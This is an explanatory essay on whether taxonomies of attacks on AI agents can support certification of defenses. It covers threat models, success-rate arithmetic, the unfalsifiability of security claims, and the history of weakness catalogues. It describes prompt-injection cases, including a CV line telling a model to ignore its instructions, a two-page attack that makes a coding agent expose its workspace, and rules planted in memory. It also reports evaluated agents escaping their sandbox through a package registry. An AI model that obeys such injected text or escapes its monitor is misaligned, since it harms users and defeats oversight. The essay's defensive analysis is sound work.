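# Can a taxonomy of attacks on AI agents be complete enough to certify defenses?

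## What an attack taxonomy is and what certifying a defense would require

An attack taxonomy sorts attacks into named classes by a stated principle. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks through tools such as email, a web browser or a code runner, and taxonomies of attacks on them often also serve as test plans. A vendor or an outside assessor runs some attacks from each class against a defense and reports how many classes the defense withstood. That report is a coverage claim, meaning a statement that someone tested a defense against a stated set of attack classes, or that the defense protects against them.

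Certification goes further than a coverage claim because an assessor formally states that a system meets specified security requirements, and other people rely on that statement without repeating the work. Whether a coverage claim can support certification depends on how complete the underlying taxonomy is, and people use "complete" for at least three different properties.

### Agents and prompt injection

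An agent system consists of at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools, according to the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The scaffolding runs a loop in which it sends the model a prompt, reads the output, carries out any tool call, and puts the result into the next prompt. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Some agents also keep a memory from one session to the next. The combination of retrieval and execution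 tools matters for security because retrieval lets in text from strangers and execution can turn that text into actions.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model then treats part of the CV as a command rather than as data. Databases had a similar problem, which programmers can now solve with queries that keep user input from running as an instruction. Current language models have no equivalent protection, because the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one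 run of text, and the model predicts what comes next.

Injection is direct when the attacker is the user, such as someone who tells a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines and reveal internal data. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker is then whoever owns or supplies that content (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic AI Security*), and the user is often the victim.

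Whether a sentence is an attack depends on its context, so no list of forbidden sentences can define these attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) imagine a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to an address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked for a summary, but the same line is a legitimate request if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A taxonomy therefore has to classify the injected text together with the user's task and the system's rules about whom to trust.

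### Threat models, adaptive attackers and success rates

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the defender is protecting. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), groups the goals of attackers on generative AI under availability (stopping the system from working), integrity (making it work wrongly), privacy and misuse. Kim and colleagues sort attackers by position. An external adversary can only plant content where the agent may find it, a user-level adversary can write into the agent's input, and an internal adversary has access to components such as the model or its memory.

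The details of a threat model matter more than its label. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) specifies an attacker who cannot see inside the model or read its system prompt, and does not know which defenses are running. The attacker does know the user's current task and gets a limited number of attempts, seeing after each one whether it worked and what the agent did. Damianakis and Psounis call these assumptions deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows the target so well. A defense could hold against a less informed attacker and fail against this one, and both results would be correct.

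A fixed attack set is a collection of attacks that the tester chooses before seeing the defense and does not change in response to it. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defense and changes the attack to defeat it. Real attackers can adapt, and in experiments, defenses that withstood fixed sets have repeatedly failed against people or programs that adapted their attacks.

Defenses are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses scenarios as the unit. In each scenario, the agent encounters data containing an attack while working on a legitimate user task, and it counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. Whether an evaluation counts attempts or tasks makes a large difference. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability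 $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.02$ and $k = 50$, this is about 64%, so the same defense could fairly be scored at 2% per attempt or 64% per task. Repeated attempts on one model are rarely independent, so the formula is only a guide.

An average also mixes harms of very different severity. CAISI contrasts sending an innocuous email to a stranger with downloading and running a malicious script. A success rate measures how often a target breaks, which is separate from the number of different ways to break it, a quantity Damianakis and Psounis call coverage.

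### Taxonomies, ranked lists, catalogues and benchmarks

In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) define a taxonomy as a classification scheme that partitions a body of knowledge and defines how the pieces relate. They want its categories to be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable (the same attack is classified the same way each time), accepted and useful, but they expect any real taxonomy to fall short of these criteria in some respect.

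Researchers classify attacks on agents by several different principles, and the classes depend on which principle they use. For example, an email might contain an instruction, composed by a person and set in white text on a white background, that tells an assistant to forward the user's invoices. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by their decisive causal mechanism, so this email counts as prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies attacks by how their text was generated, which puts the email with the heuristic attacks and apart from those found by an optimization procedure. Chang and colleagues would classify it as, among other things, hidden from the user but readable once exposed. A claim to have tested every class of attack therefore means something different under each scheme.

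Three other kinds of document resemble an attack taxonomy but serve different purposes. The first is a ranked list, which selects the most important problems and stops at a round number. The best known is the Top 10 for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organization, which ranks prompt injection first. Such a list leaves out other problems by design, so passing all ten items gives no reason to think that nothing else is wrong.

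An attack taxonomy lists things that people do to products, while a catalogue of weaknesses lists flaws in the products themselves. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues types of software and hardware weakness. Its companion, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists vulnerabilities in particular products. Many attacks may exploit the same weakness, and one attack may need several weaknesses, so a complete list of either does not provide a complete list of the other.

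A benchmark is a set of test cases with a way of scoring them. AgentDojo, a widely used one, simulates workplaces and bank accounts in which tools return data containing attacks. Chang and colleagues warn that a benchmark with thousands of samples may test only a handful of distinct attack properties, and that people then mistake its size for coverage.

### Three meanings of "complete"

A taxonomy is *complete for sorting* if every attack fits some class. This is what Howard and Longstaff mean by "exhaustive", and it is easy to achieve by adding a class called "other". A yes-or-no question also covers every attack, though less obviously, since every attack either uses an encoding or does not. A scheme with very few classes can be complete in this sense too, but its classes reveal little about the attacks in them. One taxonomy of software flaws had a place for every flaw but left some unnamed,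 because it had several "other" categories. Howard and Longstaff observed that these categories meant the flaws it identified might not be an exhaustive list.

A taxonomy is *complete for forecasting* if it already names every class that attackers will exploit. Researchers who list completeness among the virtues of a taxonomy usually mean something weaker. In *OpenSCV* (2023), a taxonomy of flaws in blockchain programs, completeness means good coverage of vulnerabilities that the literature has identified or that detection tools report. *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024) requires both that the taxonomy contain all objects and that it have a clear process for adding new ones, which is consistent if "all" means "all so far". Nickerson and colleagues' criteria for a useful taxonomy likewise include both "comprehensive" and "extendible"; *Toward a Threat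 Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies these criteria to potential misusers of AI. Vassilev and colleagues say explicitly that they do not intend their taxonomy to be exhaustive and offer it as a starting point.

A short piece of mathematics from Damianakis and Psounis shows why a missing class matters so much. Let $R_c$ be how well a target survives a best-effort attacker who may use only class $c$. One working technique is enough to break the target, so its robustness is its survival in the weakest class. Suppose $C$ is the set of all classes and a tester tries only some of them, $S$. Then

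$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c.$$

The tested figure can be too high but never too low. It is exact only if $S$ includes a class against which the defense is weakest, and nobody can identify such a class from results on the others. Testing ninety-nine classes out of a hundred well does not give 99% of the assurance, because an attacker can use the hundredth if the defense is weak there.

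Finally, a tested taxonomy is *complete for testing* if the tests in each class represent all the attacks in it. The way people build taxonomies makes this hard. Truong-Le and colleagues do not count two attacks as distinct merely because they differ in wording or in the model they target. This sensibly keeps every paraphrase from counting as a new mechanism, but the wording may decide whether an attack works. David C makes a related point about filters that block known bad phrases, noting that an attack can be rephrased in infinitely many ways. The inequality above also holds inside a class, so the strongest attack in a sample of fifty can be no stronger than the strongest attack in the class, and may be much weaker.

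### The inference from test results to a certificate

*Conformity assessment*, an overview by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Testing only determines one or more characteristics of an object. ISO/IEC's formal vocabulary, also titled *Conformity assessment* (2020), classifies assessors by their interests. If a vendor hires and controls an outside consultant, the consultant's work still counts as the vendor's own. Certification requires a third party with no such tie. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the standard's definition of attestation, which notes that the assurance does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

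All of this leaves open what the requirements are. "Blocks these 200 messages" is a requirement, and so is "resists prompt injection". The vocabulary even allows an assessor to certify a claim, so a narrow coverage claim could have its own certificate. What buyers generally want is the broad assurance, and a test against a taxonomy supports it only through a chain of reasoning:

1. The taxonomy names every class of attack that the system will face.
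2. The tests in each class represent every attack in that class.
3. The defense passed the tests.
4. The deployed system matches the tested one.
5. Therefore the deployed system is secure.

The test results provide only the third line. An assessor can check that the tested and deployed systems match by comparing their versions and settings. The first two lines are much harder to support because they concern attacks that nobody ran.

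An attack breaks the first line if its class is unnamed or out of scope. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who place malicious instructions in a tool's name or description. A team that thinks of injection as something found in documents might never test for that.

Tests stop being representative when attackers rewrite a blocked message until it works, or combine things that were tested separately. Chang and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads two web pages. The first page tells the agent to start a local web server containing its workspace files and to visit the second page. The second page tells it to open that server to the internet and send the attacker the address. Each page contains only part of the attack, so a defense that inspects them one at a time may pass both.

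A passing result can be misleading. An injected instruction may store a malicious rule in the agent's memory that takes effect in a later session. If the test ends with the first session, the scorer wrongly records the attack as blocked. A defense can also pass a single run by chance, because models do not always give the same output twice. And a defense that refuses every request passes every attack test, so a pass means little unless the assessor also checks that the agent still does its job.

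The deployed system no longer matches the tested one once someone replaces the model, adds a tool, switches on memory or changes which senders the system trusts. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for evidence on how much a control's effectiveness varies with such changes. Freezing the system would not fully solve the problem. Vassilev and colleagues note that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and that new attacks can change the assessment. A new attack can make the first or second line of the chain false even if the product has not changed.

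Even if all four premises hold, they support only security against the attackers in the threat model, not security in general. CAISI's request also covers models that pursue the wrong objective with no attacker involved, and it acknowledges that agents share ordinary flaws with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms. A taxonomy of prompt injections covers neither kind of problem.

### An invented example: an email assistant that blocks 200 attacks

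Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarizes it, remembers the user's preferences, and drafts and sends replies. The security team builds a taxonomy of injected instructions based on whether the user can see the instruction in the displayed email and whether the user can understand it without decoding. The four classes are visible plain text, hidden plain text, visible encoded text and hidden encoded text. The team writes 50 attacks for each class, each a single email from an outside sender containing an instruction to forward a confidential message to the attacker. The team runs each attack once, and the assistant forwards nothing. The company announces that it has covered all four classes, with 200 attacks and a success rate of 0%.

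The taxonomy really is complete for sorting, because every injected instruction is either visible or hidden, and either plain or encoded. The result establishes some useful things:

- This version of the assistant, with these settings, did not forward the message in any of the 200 runs.
- Hiding or encoding the instruction was not enough to get these particular attacks through.
- A high average success rate on similar emails is unlikely, if the team drew its 50 per class without favoring easy ones. At a true rate of 5%, fifty independent attempts would all fail only about 8% of the time. At 1% they would all fail about 60% of the time, so the clean result is weak evidence against a rate that low.
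- The company has a baseline. If a later version forwards the message, the team will know that something got worse.

The two questions correspond to two of the nine dimensions that Chang and colleagues use to describe injections. Each dimension has two categories, which makes $2^9 = 512$ combinations. If the 200 emails are alike in the other seven respects, they occupy four of them. Some combinations may make no sense for an email assistant, but several of the untested ones plainly do, and the result leaves these matters open along with others that no count of combinations would reveal:

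- whether an attacker who sees the first email fail can reword it until one succeeds;
- whether the same instruction works from a colleague's compromised account, which the assistant treats as trusted;
- whether an instruction to act only when the user asks to pay an invoice would lie dormant through the test and work afterwards;
- whether two emails, each harmless alone, can do together what one could not;
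- whether an attacker can plant a lasting rule in the assistant's memory;
- whether an attacker with a different goal, such as falsifying a summary, would succeed without the assistant sending anything;
- whether the assistant still obeys a user who says "do what Dana asks in her last email", since a defense that ignores every instruction in every email would also have scored 0%;
- whether any of the 200 results still holds next month, when the company gives the assistant a web browser.

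## Whether a taxonomy's completeness could be shown by argument or observation

The first premise of a certificate based on a taxonomy is that the taxonomy names every class of attack the system will face. An assessor could look for support for this premise by following systems that passed the tests and seeing whether attackers find another way in. Such observation can expose a gap but cannot show that no gaps remain. The assessor could also argue for completeness by dividing attacks into classes so that every possible attack falls into one of them. Argument is better at ruling out gaps, but mostly when the classes are too broad to test.

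### What a clean record can show

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, uses a few sets to show the limits of observation. Let $Y$ be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. Herley leaves "bad outcome" undefined and assumes only that people recognize one when it happens. If an attacker steals a user's mail, everyone can see that the system was outside $Y$. If nothing happens, observers learn much less, because the theft could still happen later. Membership of $Y$ depends on the system's whole future, so no period of use without a bad outcome can establish it, and Herley calls such a set untestable.

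Security teams therefore work with a substitute. They list goals, and if $X_i$ is the set of systems that meet goal $i$, they aim for the systems that meet all of them:

$$Y_g = \bigcap_i X_i.$$

Testers can observe whether an agent belongs to $Y_g$, but a buyer cares whether it belongs to $Y$. With an attack taxonomy, goal $i$ might be "withstands our tests for class $i$". The invented email assistant blocked all 200 attacks, so it belongs to $Y_g$ for its four classes.

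One successful attack on a system that passed every test would refute the vendor's claim that covering these classes is sufficient ($Y_g \subseteq Y$ in set terms). Observing unharmed systems can't confirm the claim, however many there are, because an untried attack may still succeed against any of them.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, find the same asymmetry in a stricter property, that no working attack exists at all. Let $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that program $P$, running on input $x$, does something forbidden within $s$ steps. Then $P$ is safe if

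$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

that is, if no input ever leads to a violation, however long the program runs. A single pair $(x,s)$ is enough to refute this, and anyone can check the pair by running the program. A million passed tests leave it open, because it also covers the inputs that nobody ran. Kang and Kim apply this to a breach in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together several vulnerabilities that were previously unknown.

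If a standards body claims that covering class $i$ is necessary, that is, $Y \subseteq X_i$, a critic could refute this only with a system that belongs to $Y but does not cover class $i$. Nobody can show that a system belongs to $Y$, so no observation can count against the claim. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not refute the rule that secure passwords must be longer, because someone might still break into the account later.

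### Why lists of classes tend to grow

A successful attack from outside the list gives a reason to add a class, but no observation gives an equally good reason to remove one. Herley describes the result as a ratchet. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes the same effect in organizations, where obsolete controls accumulate because decision makers readily believe that an extra control helps and nobody can disprove the claim that removing one would hurt.

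Password rules show how long a security assumption can go untested. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley said that it took decades to find out that much password advice was wrong. One example is the rule that passwords should contain digits and special characters. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) reports that an influential 1978 recommendation assumed this rule would push people toward random-looking strings. Hardly anyone checked for three decades, and when researchers did, they found that it had not.

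"A password needs a digit to be secure" cannot be refuted, but "requiring digits makes people choose passwords that are harder to guess" is a measurable prediction, and it proved false. A standards body could make its claims testable in the same way, by replacing "agents must defend against class $i$" with a prediction that agents with the defense will suffer fewer incidents of a specified kind, under specified conditions. Herley insists on the conditions because a defense may show no benefit until another one fails, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. The conditions must also be definite, because supporters of a claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can always dismiss contrary evidence by saying that the attackers so far were not motivated enough.

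The tendency to add entries and rarely remove them is probably weaker for attack taxonomies than for password rules. A vendor can drop a class by argument if the product lacks the part the attack needs. For example, an assistant without memory does not need tests for malicious rules stored in memory. Redundant tests also use machine time, while a redundant password rule takes some effort from every user indefinitely. Even so, a long list of classes is poor evidence of completeness, because its length mostly reflects how many attacks people have noticed and how rarely anyone deletes an entry.

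Making every defense on a long list compulsory causes a further problem, because requirements that are each reasonable can be impossible to meet together. Using a unique password for every account is enough to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. But with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each, a person would have to memorize 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorizing the first 1,362 places of π.

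### Properties that nobody wrote down, or wrote down badly

Herley's argument applies to any list, however carefully compiled. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, explains why even careful lists have gaps. Sometimes nobody knows that a system needs a certain property until an attacker exploits its absence. In other cases people know the property, but a machine can check or enforce it only once someone has specified it concretely, and an attacker may be able to violate the property while satisfying the specification.

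Böhme illustrates an unknown property with a flaw in Markup, an image editor that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. In 2023, security researchers found that when users cropped a picture, the tool only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left its data in the file (CVE-2023-21036). Someone who cropped the number out of a photo of a credit card before sharing it had therefore shared the number too. Deleting the cropped data became an explicit requirement only afterwards.

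The flaw could also count as a failure to specify a known property well. In 2018 anyone would have agreed that cropping should keep the removed part from the recipient. But a tester who checked this by looking at the cropped picture on a screen would have passed the tool, even though the data was still in the file. A taxonomy's maintainer should add a new class if the property was unknown, but improve the tests in an existing class if it was badly specified. It may be hard to tell from a single incident which is missing.

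Specifications for agents can easily go wrong. A tester might turn "the agent must not disclose private files" into "no outgoing message contains text from a private file". The coding agent described earlier, which opened its workspace to the internet and then sent the attacker only an address, would satisfy this rule while disclosing everything in the workspace. Adding a rule about web servers would fix that case but not other ways of disclosing files without putting their text in a message.

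A threat model helps only partly with unknown properties. Böhme distinguishes attacks within a threat model, attacks outside it, and attacks nobody has thought of. An assessor can list the second kind as exclusions on the certificate, but not the third. Mathematical proof does not solve this problem either, since the proof of confidentiality for seL4, an operating-system kernel, did not cover leaks through execution timing. Böhme abandons the goal of a final list and proposes revising defenses as counterexamples are found.

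### A division that leaves nothing out

There is nevertheless a good case that a complete taxonomy of attacks has existed for half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of information and unauthorized denial of use. Böhme's version is that attackers should not read or write what they are not supposed to, or disturb the service for others. It is hard to think of an attack on a computer system that involves none of these violations. Because the taxonomy classifies attacks by outcome, it already has a place for an attack invented in 2030, whatever technique that attack uses.

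Clarkson and Schneider (2009) prove an even stronger result of this kind in *Hyperproperties*. They model a system as the set of all its possible runs, and a security policy as the set of systems it allows. They prove that every security policy in this model combines two parts. One part rules out bad things that an observer could detect from finitely many finite runs and that no later behavior could undo. The other part requires good things that remain achievable whatever the observer has seen so far.

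Clarkson and Schneider are less satisfied with the traditional three outcomes. They know of no formal definition that captures all three, and they point out that the outcomes overlap, since preventing someone from reading a value could count as protecting its confidentiality or as making it unavailable. Others have found three too few. *Atomic Security Concerns* (2026) lists authenticity, accountability, non-repudiation, privacy and resilience among the properties added later, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI has a separate heading for misuse.

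A defender of the three outcomes can fit all of these cases under them. Forging a sender's name is a kind of unauthorized writing, and a chatbot that gives a user dangerous instructions has let the user read something forbidden. These answers work because "unauthorized" can stretch to cover any harm. The division is complete by definition, but a reader can't tell from the definitions where the line between authorized and unauthorized runs in a particular product, and Böhme's two obstacles make that line hard to draw. The cropped-image flaw fell under unauthorized release in the 1975 scheme from the day Google launched the tool, but this did not help anyone find it.

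Herley and van Oorschot distinguish deductive claims from inductive ones. A deductive claim follows with certainty from definitions and assumptions, so it adds no facts about the world to them. An inductive claim generalizes from observations, so it can add new facts, but a later observation can overturn it. Their example is the claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. If "more secure" means "longer", the claim is certain but uninformative. It has consequences for real systems only if attackers try to guess keys and find the longer one harder, and a key's length doesn't hinder an attacker who steals it. "Every attack is unauthorized reading, writing or disruption" is certain in the same way, but an assessor can't deduce from it that "our tests cover every attack", which is an inductive claim.

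### The cost of certainty at each level

Narrower classes give a tester more specific guidance but make it harder to show that the list of classes is complete. The table shows the email assistant example at four levels.

| Level | Example | Can anyone show that the list is complete? | What a tester gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A stranger obtains a private message | Yes, by definition | A harm to look for, but nothing to send |
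| Entry point | The attacker's text arrives in a calendar invitation | Yes for a fixed system, by listing every channel that carries text to the model | A place to put an attack |
| Mechanism | The text imitates a notice from the system's administrator | No, only that it covers the attacks people have seen | A kind of attack to write |
| Individual attack | One particular invitation, word for word | No, because there are far too many possible messages | An exact test to run |

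Published taxonomies show the same pattern. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on prompt security, first divides attacks by whether the attacker works through the public interface or has access to the model's own computations. Those two options cover the possibilities fairly well. To categorize where attacks intervene and what mechanisms they use, the researchers had to read the literature and revise their categories over several rounds, and they let one attack have several labels.

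In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers on attacks against language models and sorted them into 507 narrow categories. They also built a grid of 24 cells from four targets, such as hijacking tools or disrupting the service, and six techniques. They describe the grid as "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive over the corpus". That claim covers only the papers they read, so it can be true even if attackers use attacks that don't fit the grid.

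Of the 507 narrow categories in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 106 contain no attack from any of the papers. The researchers added these from other literature or by reasoning about what attackers might do. Another 60 are catch-alls that each hold ten or more different techniques, and the largest, for subtle changes to images, holds 126. A tester who tries one technique from that group can count the category as covered without testing the other 125. The taxonomy also keeps growing, since about 18% of newly reported attacks extend it. The researchers treat that rate as approximate because their software tends to miss lesser-known attacks.

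A vendor could truthfully report very different coverage figures for the same set of tests, depending on the level at which coverage is counted and how the cells are weighted. Iyer and colleagues checked three widely used benchmarks against the grid. Together, the benchmarks include at least one test for three of the four targets (75%), but they reach at most six of the 24 cells (25%). Weighting each cell by the number of narrow categories it contains raises the second figure to about 80%, because the benchmarks concentrate on the attacks that researchers have studied most.

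Even a class that is complete by definition may need a test that compares several runs of a system. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that they must not depend on secrets, even though some runs print the secret. A system that always prints the secret breaks the policy, but one of its runs could look exactly like a run of the first system. To find out whether the email assistant leaks a confidential message, a tester may therefore have to compare its replies with and without that message in the inbox. Checking each reply separately for forbidden words could miss a leak that shows only in how the replies differ.

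### Adding a time limit, a fixed system and a bounded attacker

Herley's argument concerns claims with no end date. A claim that an event will occur, Herley writes, is impossible to falsify "unless an interval is specified". Most certificates could specify an interval, name a software version and describe the attacker, so the argument may not fully apply to them.

The strict version fails for claims with a time limit. People can check at the end of 2027 whether the claim "This assistant will not forward a confidential message to a stranger in 2027" was true. A time limit also makes it possible to test claims that a defense is necessary. If someone claims that every assistant without a certain defense will suffer a theft within the year, one assistant that lacks the defense and suffers no theft that year refutes the claim.

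In practice, the evidence arrives only when the certificate expires. It describes the past year, and the next may bring new attackers. A quiet year may also mean only that few people tried. Herley considers an attack that hits one user in a million per year. At that rate, a vendor with 100,000 users should expect 0.1 incidents a year and would see none in about 90% of years, with or without a defense.

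Observers also have to notice the harm, as Herley assumes they will. Anyone who reviewed the record of Google's image editor at the end of 2021 would have found three years with no recorded harm, because the harm had gone unnoticed.

Fixing the system also helps by making the possibilities finite. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle someone could prove it safe by checking every state it can reach. Kang and Kim accept this but answer that real machines have billions of bits, so no defender could finish the check. An agent's inputs raise the same problem. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ possible messages of 100 tokens, the length of a short email.

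A fixed system may have few enough entry points for someone to list them all. An engineer with access to the assistant's code can find every place where text reaches the model, including message bodies, senders' names, attachments and stored memories. Kang and Kim make a similar point about an isolated environment, where a monitor that blocks forbidden actions works only if every way out passes through it. If people can list the ways out, they can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the deployed system. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left their environment through the package registry, a source of software components and the only part of the environment with limited internet access. The monitor did not cover that path. A complete list of entry points or exits is therefore achievable, at least until someone adds a connection.

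Bounding the attacker is the hardest of the three, at least for agents. Herley separates assumptions about what attackers cannot do from assumptions about what they can do. If an assessor assumes that outsiders cannot send mail from a colleague's account, one compromised account exposes the mistake. If the assessor wrongly assumes that outsiders can do something, no observation reveals the error, but the usual result is some unnecessary defense. A claim that a defense is sufficient depends on assumptions about what attackers cannot do, and successful attacks can disprove those assumptions.

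Cryptographers have used assumptions of this kind successfully. The security of a method for exchanging secret keys may depend on a few specific mathematical problems being too hard to solve. Herley and van Oorschot argue that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". After reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised such a method, researchers could work out where the weakness might lie because they had so few assumptions to examine.

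Agents have no obvious counterpart. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that it is unclear what the security assumption for AI agents could be, and that provable defenses are very hard to build without one. An assessor can assume that an attacker gets ten attempts, and the vendor can enforce this by limiting how many messages the assistant accepts from a stranger. But the claim that nobody can find ten emails that mislead the model doesn't rest on anything like a hard mathematical problem. It is another inductive claim, because the main reason to believe it is the model's past success against other emails.

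With all three limits in place, the vendor can make a much better claim, for example that version 4.1 of the assistant, for the next 90 days, will not forward a confidential message because of instructions in up to ten emails from an outside sender. People can refute this claim, and after 90 days they can largely confirm it, provided that they would notice a theft. The taxonomy's list of entry points can also be complete, because everything the attacker controls arrives in those ten emails. But when the assessor signs, they still don't know whether any possible wording of the emails would work. To settle that in advance, they need either a proof that holds whatever the emails contain or a good reason to think that the tested emails represent the rest.

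## How catalogues of software weaknesses grew from the 1970s to 2026

People have compiled lists of the ways software can be insecure for about fifty years, long enough to see whether such a list ever stops changing. These catalogues are only a rough guide to how taxonomies of attacks on AI agents will develop, because they mostly list weaknesses rather than attacks. But their compilers also had to decide where one class ends and the next begins, and whether anything was missing.

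### Flaw studies before the catalogues

In the 1970s, two American projects collected known flaws in operating systems and looked for general types. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott et al., 1976), the report of the RISOS project, sorted flaws into seven classes. One class covers system routines that fail to check the values a program passes to them. Another, inadequate serialization, covers cases where something can change after the system checks it but before the system acts on it. The seventh, "exploitable logic error", is broad enough to include most flaws that don't fit the other six.

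In the final report of the Protection Analysis project, Bisbey and Hollingworth (1978) settled on four main classes of flaw. They wanted to describe each type of flaw as a pattern precise enough for someone with little security expertise to search an operating system for it. The searches proved hard to automate.

Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, gave each of 50 flaws three labels instead of one, recording how it got into the system, when, and where. A year later Taimur Aslam, a student at Purdue University, classified flaws in Unix. He separated coding faults from faults that emerge only when someone installs or runs a program under the wrong conditions, and wrote a series of questions so that different people would classify each fault the same way. In his 1998 doctoral thesis, also from Purdue, Ivan Krsul traced many vulnerabilities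 to assumptions that programmers make about a program's surroundings and that an attacker can make false.

### One flaw in several classes

Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, argued that the existing schemes do not give each flaw a single place. The class depends on whose viewpoint the classifier takes and on the level of abstraction. One of their examples is a flaw in xterm, a program that opens a terminal window on Unix machines. xterm could record a session in a log file chosen by the user. It ran with the system administrator's privileges, so it had to check that the user was allowed to write to that file. An attacker could exploit the check as follows:

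1. The attacker asks xterm to log to an ordinary file that the attacker owns.
2. xterm checks whether the attacker may write to that file, and the answer is yes.
3. Before xterm opens the file, the attacker deletes it and puts a link to the system's password file under the same name.
4. xterm opens that name with administrator privileges and records the session in the password file, where the attacker can now type in a new account.

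People who understand the xterm flaw correctly can still classify it differently. A programmer who reads the code would probably choose the RISOS class for inadequate serialization, because checking the file and opening it should have been a single step. Someone responsible for the machine's access rules might choose inadequate authorization, since a user wrote to a file without permission. From the attacker's side, the flaw also fits the RISOS class for prohibitions that users can get around. Aslam's scheme is ambiguous too. The code contains a synchronization error, which is a coding fault, but an administrator could also call it a configuration error to have installed xterm with such wide privileges.

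Overlap between classes makes coverage figures unreliable. A vendor who tests for the xterm flaw could report one class covered or three, and two vendors who run the same test could report different classes. This is a different problem from incompleteness, because a flaw that fits three classes still has a place on the list.

### What the catalogue was for

MITRE began grouping vulnerabilities for its CVE list in 1999. MITRE's *History* explains that these groups were too rough to describe what a code-analysis tool can find. "Buffer overflow" was a single group, but a tool might find some kinds of overflow and miss others. In 2005 MITRE produced a finer list called PLOVER, with 290 types of weakness and over 1,500 real vulnerabilities as examples. MITRE derived these types from reported vulnerabilities, so PLOVER mainly described what people had already found.

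The intended readers were organizations that bought software and wanted assurance that it had no *known* types of flaw. Martin, Christey and Jarzombek observed in *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* that these buyers could not tell which analysis tool suited a job, because vendors had no common terms for what their tools covered. With a shared list, a vendor could state which weaknesses its tool looked for in a given programming language, and others could check the statement. The paper describes the 290 types as "not exhaustive".

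Two years later, *Being Explicit about Security Weaknesses* (Martin, Barnum and Christey) described how the checking would work. NIST was preparing test programs with planted weaknesses, organized by CWE type and varying in complexity. The programs would also include correct code that closely resembled each weakness, so testers could count a tool's false alarms as well as its misses. A vendor would publicly declare which weaknesses its tool covered and publish test results for them.

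Comparing detection tools does not require a complete list of weaknesses. If one tool finds 200 of 300 listed weaknesses and another finds 120, the comparison is informative even if another thousand are unlisted. Certifying that a product has no weaknesses would require a list that includes the other thousand. Coverage claims began as a way to compare tools, so a buyer who reads one as a statement about a product's security is using the list for more than its founders did.

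### From 290 types to 956

PLOVER became the main source for the Common Weakness Enumeration. Martin and colleagues merged it with over 90 concepts from CLASP, a method for secure development, over 110 from the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms taxonomy, and material from thirteen other public sources. The first draft, in 2006, had almost 500 weaknesses. The merger took about six months, far too short a time for some 200 new kinds of flaw to have appeared, so most of the increase came from existing lists. Sixteen organizations then agreed to contribute their private knowledge under non-disclosure agreements, and by December 2006 the fifth draft had over 600 entries.

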